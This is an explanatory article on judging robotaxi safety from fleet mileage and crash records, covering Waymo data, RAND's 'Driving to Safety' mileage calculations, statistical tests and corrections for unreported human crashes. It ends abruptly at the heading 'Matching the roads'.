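# Fleet miles as evidence of safety in autonomous driving, and the lessons for medicine and other high-stakes uses of AI

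## Driverless cars, crash rates and the basic terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human supervising. Several companies now run taxi services on such systems with nobody behind the wheel. Developers usually estimate the cars' safety by dividing crashes by miles driven and comparing the result with the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads. Most of the public data comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have had about 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Outside researchers, using data from fewer miles, also found a lower crash rate than for humans. The strength of this evidence depends on who was driving, which roads the cars used and how many crashes there were to count. Engineers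 and doctors face much the same problem when they infer that something is safe because it has long been used without accidents.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, describes the upper levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, which includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, the human must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 3 system needs no constant supervision in specified conditions, but a person must still sit in the driver's seat and intervene on request. Such cars are very rare. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving under certain conditions with no human supervision. A Level 5 system would drive without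 human input under all conditions, but none exists yet.

The levels describe what a system is designed to do, so they do not show who was watching the road on a given mile. Companies also test Level 4 cars with an employee at the wheel, who can take over when the software is about to make a mistake. Engineers call this a disengagement, and the crash that might have followed does not appear in the record. A low crash rate over supervised miles therefore measures the software and its supervisor together, and the crash count cannot be used to separate their contributions. The supervisor may even make driving less safe at times. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partial automation tires drivers' attention and that many of them trust the system too much.

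The same problem affects the largest mileage figure in the industry. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reported that in February 2026 Waymo announced 200 million miles without a human at the wheel, a week after Tesla had put its owners' total with its Full Self-Driving software at more than 8 billion. Tesla's number is forty times larger, but it is evidence about owners driving with assistance, who were responsible throughout and could choose the trips on which to switch the software on.

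Rider-only miles are miles that a vehicle covers with no human driver or safety monitor inside. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, also excludes miles driven by someone remotely. Only rider-only miles measure the machine's driving alone, because no human driver can take over from the software. A Waymo car in an unusual situation can still contact a human agent for information about the scene, so strictly the record reflects the car's driving with remote support available. Waymo reports that an independent audit found this assistance in line with industry practice.

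Despite the name, rider-only miles include those a car drives empty to its next customer or to a charging depot. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found in state data for the third quarter of 2026 that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger.

Separating driverless crashes from supervised ones changes the crash rate. Between 2021 and 2024 IIHS identified 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, of which 64 happened in driverless operation. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, that is about 1.3 crashes per million miles. Dividing all 89 by the same mileage would give about 1.8, but that figure would include crashes from supervised driving without the miles driven under supervision.

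### From test miles to robotaxi fleets

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and by 2015 its cars had covered about 1.3 million test miles in self-driving mode, with test drivers aboard. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. According to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, it passed its first million miles without a driver only in January 2023, after tens of millions of miles on public roads in the preceding decade. The driverless total reached 7.14 million by the end of October 2023 and, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), 127 million by September 2025. Through June 2026 it was 271.3 million: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in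 Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. A newer total is available only second-hand, from 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), which reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Waymo's autonomous miles above 300 million in late October 2026. A month later Waymo's published crash data still ended with June, so 271.3 million remains the figure to use for comparisons with human drivers.

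Other companies also run driverless cars. Zoox carries the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas in vehicles without steering wheels, and in November 2026 it began rides for employees and their friends and families in Santa Monica, according to the L.A. Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Tesla offers driverless rides in Texas and Florida. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of Tesla's autonomous vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide operate in parts of cities such as Wuhan, Beijing and Shenzhen, and WeRide also runs driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi with Uber, according to *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın* from the Turkish portal Mynet.

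Outsiders can say little about the safety of American driverless fleets other than Waymo's. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order, but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. As of July 2026, the other companies did not, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

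### Exposure and crash rates

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. For cars it is normally measured in miles; for aircraft it may be flight hours, and for a medical device the number of patients. A count of failures means little without it. Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since their launch in Austin in mid-2025. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its own service areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering a total of 100,000 miles would have no injury crash about two times in three, so a clean record over that distance would be unremarkable. Over 100 million miles they would have around 377, and a clean record would be very surprising. Tesla gives no mileage with its claim. According to Asianet Newsable, Tesla first ran a few of its taxis wholly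 without supervision in January 2026, so the claim also covers several months when all of them had some supervision. Tesla's claim is also limited to injuries that the cars "caused", while Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by exposure, usually given per million miles. The severity must be stated because scrapes vastly outnumber deaths, and a fleet may do well on one and badly on the other. Waymo's comparisons use a crashed-vehicle rate, which is the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity divided by miles. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. A taxi operator's record normally contains only its own car, so the human benchmark, which is the crash rate expected of human drivers under matched conditions, must also count vehicles rather than crashes.

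Companies sometimes invert the crash rate and quote miles per crash, which is a poor scale for comparisons. Suppose one system travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmark by 250,000 miles, but converting the figures to crashes per million miles shows that the first system cut crashes by 25% and the second by 50%. Waymo takes this example from a checklist of good research practice for such studies, and the same caution applies to any headline that gives only miles per crash.

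### The operational design domain

A mile driven in a dense city centre on a wet night also carries different risks from one driven in a suburb on a dry morning. A system's developer chooses the roads, places, speeds and weather in which it is meant to drive, and this set of conditions is called the operational design domain. For a robotaxi, it starts with a service area that the company maps in detail and the car does not leave. According to Mynet, some companies at first keep their cars off freeways or away from complicated left turns.

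A crash rate describes the domain in which the cars drove the miles. Waymo's comparison with humans covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage was still too small to analyse, and the cities in it have little or no snowfall. The comparison covers five metropolitan areas, whereas the company was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The domain also keeps changing. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of service area across five of its markets in a single week of that month.

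It can also shrink, and two setbacks in 2026 show why the boundary matters. In May, Waymo recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one of its cars off a road in San Antonio; by October the company said it had fixed the problem. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused all its freeway operations. The published comparison includes neither San Antonio nor freeway driving, so the 82% figure does not apply to either.

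### Chance and the confidence interval

Even with the domain fixed, a crash count is partly luck. Whether a car crashes on a given mile depends on coincidences, such as another driver running a red light just as the car enters a junction. Each mile carries a tiny chance of a crash, and the number of crashes varies from month to month.

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a month at a true rate of exactly one crash per million miles would average four crashes a month. If crashes are independent and the rate never changes, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts, gives exactly four crashes in only about one month in five. About one month in twenty would have eight or more, and about one in fifty-five would have none. Someone who saw eight crashes in March and one in April might think a software update had made the cars much safer, even though the software had not changed.

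In practice the true rate is unknown and the analyst has only the count. A confidence interval is the range of true rates compatible with that count at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. Over many uses, 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95 times in 100. If the fleet has four crashes in 4 million miles, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.6 crashes per million miles. If human drivers on the same roads crash at a rate of 2 per million, the fleet's observed rate is half theirs, but luck could explain the difference because 2 lies inside the interval. If the human rate were 3, which is above the interval, the same four crashes would be enough to call the fleet better. With ten times the exposure, 40 crashes in 40 million miles, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.4, and a human rate of 2 also falls outside it.

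Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing robotaxi and human crash rates comes from the smaller robotaxi record, so a few hundred million robotaxi miles can be informative even though Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year. Waymo demonstrated this with its record of 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed over 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human benchmark. It held those numbers fixed and varied the human mileage from 10 million upwards. The difference was statistically significant even at 10 million human miles, and the confidence interval hardly changed beyond 100 million. The strength of the comparison depends mainly on how many events the fleet has recorded and how far its rate is from the benchmark, which is a severe limit for very rare events. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and even a fleet with no fatal crashes would need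 hundreds of millions of miles for such a comparison, according to a 2016 RAND Corporation calculation.

The interval accounts only for chance. The true uncertainty is greater than calculated if the human benchmark misses half the crashes, or if one fault can make many cars crash on the same day.

### Looking back and looking forward

People can use fleet miles to judge whether a fleet has been safe so far and whether its next release, with new software, new hardware or a new city, will be safe. These two questions are easy to confuse.

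Waymo keeps them apart on its own safety pages. Its crash comparison pools nearly all rider-only miles, whichever software version drove them. Waymo says that analysing smaller portions would reduce statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real difference, and that researchers judging automatic emergency braking routinely pool systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is sound for the backward question, because a city needs the whole record to know whether robotaxis have injured fewer people than human drivers would have. The pooled average is also weighted towards recent software, since more than half of the 271.3 million miles date from after September 2025.

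A release that goes out tomorrow, however, has no rider-only miles. Applying the old rate to it requires assuming that the new version drives at least as well as its predecessors on the roads where it will operate, which the crash record cannot establish. Waymo therefore bases its release decisions on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and uses the crash data as a check afterward. The company argues that good results after each release build confidence in the process that approved it, and so in that process's later approvals. That is a reasonable inference about how well Waymo judges its own software, provided that the next change is of a kind the process has handled before.

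## How many miles it takes to show that a rare event is rare

Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, but Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year, so the rate was only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, the RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was safer. At the time, Google's cars had had 11 crashes in 1.3 million test miles, two with injuries and none with deaths. Those were too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. The required distance ranged from millions of miles to hundreds of billions, depending on the kind of harm and what the fleet had to show.

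### A record with no failures

A fleet needs the fewest miles to show that deaths are rare if no one dies. If F is the chance of a death on any one mile, the chance of completing that mile without one is R = 1 − F. If the miles are independent, the chance of completing n miles without a death is Rⁿ. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 90% chance of no deaths over 10 million miles and a 34% chance over 100 million.

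To claim with confidence C that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough that a human-level fleet would stay clean with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996. For the human death rate, ln(R) is −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

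The "rule of three" approximates the same calculation. When F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the required distance is about 3 divided by the failure rate. Conversely, after n miles with no failures, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The rule applies to any kind of exposure. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as 1 in 100.

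It is easy to forget the 3 in the rule of three. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumed that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours at 30 miles per hour, and concluded that 30 million miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car matched them. But human drivers with that rate would average one fatal accident over 30 million miles, and would have none 37% of the time. The rule gives 90 million miles.

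Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the distance from 275 million miles to about 420 million. Lowering it to 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes use for components, reduces the distance to 64 million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true rate were worse than the claimed limit, the fleet would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record over that distance. The probability that the fleet is safe is a different quantity, which also depends on what engineers knew about the fleet before it drove. Such knowledge can reduce the miles required.

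### Measuring a rate and beating a benchmark

Real fleets crash, and Kalra and Paddock next asked how many miles it would take to measure a death rate to within 20%. The precision depends on the number of deaths. A Poisson count that averages x has a standard deviation of √x, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. That share is 20% when x is (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the imaginary fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to reach 96 deaths. Measuring to within 10% would take four times as long.

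A regulator may care less about the exact rate than about whether it is lower than the human one. For that, the upper end of the fleet's interval has to fall below the human rate, H. Only the upper end matters, so the test uses 1.645 standard deviations instead of 1.96. If the fleet's true rate is λ, it will average nλ deaths over n miles, and human drivers would average nH. The fleet passes if nλ + 1.645√(nλ) is less than nH, which means that n must be at least

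n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate, this calculation gives 5 billion miles. Human drivers would average 54 deaths over that distance and the fleet 43, a difference just large enough to pass the test.

But 43 deaths is only the fleet's average. About half the time, the fleet would have more deaths than that by chance and fail the test despite being safer, so the test's statistical power is only 50%. Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.645 in the formula with 1.645 + 0.842, because a normally distributed quantity falls below its average plus 0.842 standard deviations 80% of the time. The required distance grows to 11 billion miles. Over that distance, the fleet would average 99 deaths against 124 for human drivers, and it could have up to 106 and still pass.

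Wrongly declaring a fleet safer than human drivers exposes the public to it, while failing to recognise a safer fleet keeps people in more dangerous cars for longer. The 95% confidence level limits the chance of the first error and statistical power limits the chance of the second, so regulators need studies to report both.

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for reported injuries and reported crashes, which are far more frequent than deaths:

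| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, at 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

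Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so each figure in the injury column is about a seventieth of the one for deaths. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applied the same logic to less harmful events. Waymo judged that 6.1 million miles, driven with trained operators aboard, were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in how often low-severity collisions happen.

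### The size of the improvement

The 20% improvement was only an example, and the answer depends heavily on it. If A is the improvement as a fraction, then λ = (1 − A)H, and the distance for 80% power becomes

n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

Because A is squared, small improvements take far more miles to confirm than large ones. A fleet only 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock called "almost ludicrous". By the same formula, a fleet 80% better would need 177 million. A safer fleet therefore needs fewer miles to be distinguished from human drivers, although its death rate takes more miles to measure precisely because there are fewer deaths to count.

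The figure of 177 million miles is too low, however, because RAND's formulas approximate the Poisson distribution with a normal one. Kalra and Paddock recommend this only when the expected count is above 30, and over 177 million miles human drivers would average 1.9 deaths and the better fleet 0.4. Human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about one time in seven. Even a fleet with no deaths would therefore fall short of 95% confidence, so no fleet could pass the test that supposedly has 80% power.

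An exact test uses the Poisson probabilities directly. The analyst sets the most deaths a fleet can have and still pass, then finds the distance at which a fleet only as safe as human drivers would pass 5% of the time. If no deaths are allowed, the distance is 275 million miles, but a fleet that is 80% better would average 0.6 deaths over that distance and pass only 55% of the time. Allowing one death lengthens the test to 435 million miles and raises the power to 75%. Allowing two lengthens it to 578 million miles and raises the power to 87%. Because deaths come in whole numbers, no distance gives exactly 80% power, and 578 million miles is the shortest that gives at least 80%.

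The next table compares RAND's formula with exact tests for other improvements, using RAND's human rates throughout.

| Improvement over human drivers | Deaths, RAND's formula | Deaths, exact test | Injuries, exact test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 215 billion miles | about 220 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion | about 13 billion | 180 million |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 25 million |
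| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 8.2 million |

RAND's formula underestimates the miles needed, even when deaths are plentiful. It bases its allowance for chance on the variation in the fleet's own death count. That count varies less than it would for a fleet only as safe as human drivers. The error is small for small improvements, but for an 80% improvement the formula gives less than a third of the miles needed.

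These distances also apply only if the analyst fixes the test in advance and runs it once. Suppose a company checks its record at 275, 435 and 578 million miles and announces success as soon as it passes. A fleet no better than human drivers would then pass at least one check about 9% of the time instead of 5%, and more frequent checks would raise that further. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, warns that growing data makes this kind of selection easier, because an analyst with many outcomes to choose from can wait for one to become significant. The paper recommends publishing benchmarks early, with a calculation of when significant results are likely, and fixing the reporting period before any analysis. Waymo says it evaluates each outcome when an earlier power analysis indicates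 that a significant result is possible, but outsiders can hold the company to that only if they see the power analysis before the results.

### Injuries and deaths since 2016

When RAND released the study, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety and reliability, according to Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*. This proved too pessimistic for harms less severe than death. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found significantly fewer third-party claims for both property damage and bodily injury after only 3.8 million rider-only miles. Its human benchmark used more than 600,000 claims over an estimated 125 billion miles. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) attributes Swiss Re's result to the size of the difference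 and to intervals narrow enough to reveal it. By 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers had found an injury-crash rate 80% below the human benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

Such results are consistent with RAND's calculations. RAND said in its summary that test-driving could not supply enough evidence about deaths or injuries, but it also said in the study that comparing injuries and crashes would become practical once cars were at least 25% better than human drivers. If Waymo's own estimate of 82% fewer injury crashes is about right, the distance needed is a small fraction of the 161 million miles RAND calculated for a 20% improvement.

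Injury events are also more frequent in Waymo's comparison than in RAND's. RAND used a national rate of 77 injured people per 100 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for surface streets is 377 vehicles in injury crashes per 100 million miles, including an allowance for crashes not reported to the police. At that rate, an exact test of a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes needs about 1.7 million miles.

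Fleets also grew. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year, and in 2016 no known fleet was that large. Waymo's rider-only total rose by about 144 million miles in the nine months to June 2026, so its cars now cover 1.7 million miles in little more than three days. A fleet that size could drive enough miles to show even a 20% reduction in injury crashes.

Even this growth has not produced enough miles to show a reduction in deaths. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles through June 2026, just short of the 275 million at which a record with no deaths would first count as evidence of a rate below RAND's benchmark. That is less than half of the 578 million needed for a reasonable chance of confirming an 80% reduction. If the fleet kept up its recent pace, it would pass 578 million around the beginning of 2028. That is much sooner than the centuries RAND estimated,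 but it assumes that the cars reduce deaths by as much as they appear to reduce injuries. If the true reduction in deaths were 50%, the fleet would need 1.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them. The growth of Waymo's fleet does not refute their answer, because its rider-only miles come from a service already open to the public. That service is more like the pilot studies RAND recommended as an intermediate step than a test completed before release.

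### What the calculation assumes

As Zhao and colleagues explain, the model behind RAND's figures assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure and that what happens on one mile has no effect on any other. It also assumes that the vehicle and its driving conditions do not change during the test. RAND's first formula treats each mile as a separate trial, while its later ones use the Poisson distribution, but *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) notes that the difference between the two methods is negligible for events this rare.

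The assumptions about the world are more doubtful. If a company improves its software during the test, the result is an average over several systems, and many good early miles may mask a fault that appears late. Deaths are not fully independent either, since one crash can kill several people. Three deaths in one crash give less information about how often the cars crash than three deaths in three crashes, but RAND's method counts them the same way. A fault shared by the whole fleet would violate the assumption of independence much more seriously.

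The calculation also treats the human rate as a known number. Kalra and Paddock gave three reasons to doubt this. One year's deaths are only a sample of how safely people drive, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and human driving itself changes. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In 2024 it was 1.20, according to Scanlon and colleagues' paper on scientific consensus. Using the 2024 rate would reduce the required miles from 578 million to about 525 million, while safer human driving would increase them.

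The same Waymo paper criticizes RAND for counting people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Smith, quoted in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), counted vehicles and calculated that 99% confidence would require 300 million miles without a fatal crash. That implies a human rate of about 1.5 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. RAND's death rate would require about 420 million miles at the same confidence. At 95% confidence, counting vehicles would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to roughly 195 million.

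Location makes a larger difference. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that among the 50 most populous American urban areas, passenger vehicles in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 7.5 times the rate in Boston. On average, the rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. No single mileage threshold works for every fleet, because the miles needed are inversely proportional to the human crash rate. A fleet in Boston would need 7.5 times as many miles as one in Memphis to demonstrate the same percentage improvement.

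RAND's calculations are still useful for checking whether a safety claim is too bold. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list by one of Zhao's co-authors, argues that it helps to ask whether a claim would hold even if nothing had changed and every mile were relevant. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim under those ideal conditions, more realistic assumptions about changing software and roads will not usually make the claim hold, unless there is strong evidence of safety from outside the mileage record.

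### Testing for "not much worse"

A regulator could also ask for less than proof that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock suggest that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if people expected the cars to be better than human drivers but agreed to accept ones that were at most slightly worse. The regulator first chooses a margin, such as 20%. The evidence then has to show that the fleet's rate is below 1.2 times the human rate, instead of below the human rate.

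For a fleet that is really 20% better than human drivers, this margin doubles the gap that the test has to detect, from 20% of the human rate to 40%. In RAND's formula, the required distance is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it drops from 11 billion miles to 2.8 billion. With a 10% margin, it would be 5 billion. The reduction is smaller for a much safer fleet, because its rate is already far below the limit. For a fleet that is 80% better, an exact test needs 363 million miles with a 20% margin and 578 million to show superiority.

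Non-inferiority testing makes the greatest difference for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers. However far it drove, such a fleet would be unlikely to pass an ordinary test of whether it is safer than they are. In a non-inferiority test with a 10% margin, it would need about 57 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing.

A 20% margin weakens the conclusion, because a fleet that passes may still be somewhat more dangerous than human drivers. If cars with a death rate 20% higher than that of human drivers had driven every American mile in 2024, nearly 8,000 more people would have died. Statisticians can calculate how many miles each margin requires, but whether to accept that risk in return for earlier deployment is a political choice, and the regulator has to make it before seeing the fleet's results.

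## Making robotaxi and human crash records comparable

More miles make a crash rate more precise, but the comparison with human drivers also has to be fair. Companies report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while most data on human crashes comes from the police. The two sources define a crash differently and cover different mixes of roads. Researchers correct for these differences before comparing the rates. Without one of these corrections, Waymo's claimed 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

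### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's original Standing General Order required companies to report any impact that "results or allegedly results in any property damage, injury, or fatality", with no minimum for the damage. Even scraping the undercarriage while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, as IIHS points out. Companies also had to report collisions between other road users if their own car's driving might have contributed. State rules for human drivers are laxer and differ widely. The threshold is $1,000 of damage in California and $300 in Arizona, according to the 2023 benchmark paper by Scanlon and colleagues, while Pennsylvania counts only crashes after which a vehicle needs towing.

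An amendment that took effect in 2025 brought the damage threshold for reporting automated-car crashes closer to those for human drivers. Totals from before and after the change are hard to compare, because a company's reported crashes could fall even if its cars drove no better. The change matters much less for injuries and airbag deployments, which companies have had to report throughout. Records of minor crashes still don't fully match. IIHS notes that companies risk more than private drivers if they fail to report a crash, and that their cars carry expensive sensors, so a light bump can exceed the threshold.

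NHTSA created the order mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. An investigator looking for a defect needs to know what the car did in a crash but can work without the fleet's mileage. Companies do not have to report that mileage or how many of the miles had a human at the wheel. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the system was not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand on a large scale.

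Companies file more crash reports than there are crashes. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* began with 3,773 filings from all companies up to August 2026. Companies file updates to earlier reports, and two companies may report the same crash, as Cruise and its parent General Motors did 149 times. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads, incidents that were not crashes and cases in which the automation was off, Jang had 2,450 crashes, so counting every filing as a crash would overstate the total by about half. Companies also describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who kept only the "None" entries from 2021 to 2024 would have 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

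Researchers then have to discard crashes that police would never have recorded. IIHS judged from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. It counted every crash with an airbag deployment, but usually left out a crash if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. It kept only 22% of 736 crashes. The method relies partly on the companies' own written accounts, which can omit important facts. When Jang had a language model classify crashes from the written accounts, it wrongly rated 18% of those with airbag deployments as too minor for the police, because the deployment was recorded only in a separate field on the form.

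Waymo avoids most of this judgement by comparing outcomes that both records capture fairly well, mainly injuries and airbag deployments. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was parked in a valid space, because police data excludes such vehicles too. Towing is a less reliable measure of severity, because operators tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. In Jang's data, tow trucks removed only the robotaxi after 791 crashes and removed the other vehicle after 159.

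### Crashes and crashed vehicles

The human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes. Scanlon and colleagues illustrate this with a town of six cars that each drive 2,000 miles in a year. Two of the cars collide, and a third runs off the road and hits an object. The town has had two crashes in 12,000 miles, or one per 6,000 miles. But three cars have crashed, or one per 4,000 miles. A robotaxi that also crashed once every 4,000 miles would be as safe as the town's drivers, but it would look 50% worse if compared with the rate of one crash per 6,000 miles.

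The error is larger with national figures. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The average crash involved 1.78 vehicles, so a fleet that matched human drivers would appear to crash 78% more often if an analyst compared its crashed vehicles per mile with the human rate of crashes per mile.

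Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in several studies published between 2015 and 2024. In one of them, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) used 42 crashes from California's test programme to claim that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) recounts. Counting crashes instead of vehicles explains less than a factor of two in that result. The study also did not adjust for the much lower reporting threshold for automated cars, or for where they drove. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) still gives the human baseline as 2.1 crashes per million miles, which is misleading when compared with a robotaxi fleet's rate.

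A rate of injured people per mile would avoid the problem of counting vehicles, but companies report only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. Waymo's comparison can therefore show that its cars are in fewer injury crashes, but not how many people each crash injures.

### Crashes missing from police records

Many people who crash never tell the police. The usual American estimates of unreported crashes come from a 2023 study for NHTSA by Blincoe and colleagues, who combined a telephone survey with insurance records, police reports and other sources. They estimated that 31.9% of injury crashes go unreported. Since that leaves 68.1% in police data, researchers divide the recorded number by 0.681, which multiplies it by about 1.47. They don't correct the number of fatal crashes, because they assume that the police hear of every one. In San Francisco, the correction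 raised Scanlon and colleagues' injury benchmark from 3.98 to 5.82 crashed vehicles per million miles, a factor of 1.46.

Waymo applies this correction to human injury crashes but not to its own, because it says it reports every crash its sensors detect. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, against a corrected benchmark of 3.77. Removing the correction, by dividing the benchmark by 1.46, lowers it to about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The effect is greater where Waymo's advantage is smaller. In Los Angeles, the reduction would fall from 65% to 49%.

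Some correction is clearly right, because Waymo's count includes minor and merely alleged injuries that might never reach the police if both drivers were human. The size of the correction is uncertain. Blincoe's estimate is national, although reporting varies from place to place, and it relies on data more than a decade old. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco study that compared hospital and police records and found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants with severe injuries. According to studies collected in *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), about two-thirds of road injuries in Queensland had no matching police record, and French police recorded 38% of casualties. If police records also missed two-thirds of injury crashes in Waymo's cities, Waymo's reduction would be about 91%. Waymo's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty, which the company says is hard to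 calculate for an estimate built from so many sources.

Airbag deployments provide a check, because Waymo does not correct for unreported ones. Its cars were in crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle 0.29 times per million miles, against a human benchmark of 1.61. That is also a reduction of 82%, so the evidence for a large improvement does not depend on Blincoe's estimate. Police probably miss some human crashes with airbag deployments too, and counting them would make the reduction larger.

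Comparisons of minor crashes are much less reliable. Waymo's safety page gives two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%, and attributes both to Blincoe. The second is probably a mistake, since Scanlon and colleagues list Blincoe's estimate as 59.7% and *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) cites it as 60%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 82% figure, which uses only the correction for injuries.

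Other researchers get very different answers for property damage. Blanco and colleagues used recordings from instrumented cars and estimated in 2016 that 84% of such crashes go unreported. The national benchmark for crashes with any damage is 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles with Blincoe's correction and 19.8 with Blanco's. For San Francisco, the two methods give 10.5 and 17.6, but a study that tracked mostly ride-hail drivers in the city found 64.9 crashes per million miles. Depending on the source, a robotaxi fleet with 15 minor crashes per million miles could have a higher crash rate than human drivers or less than a quarter of theirs. Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend comparing more serious outcomes where possible.

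### Matching the roads

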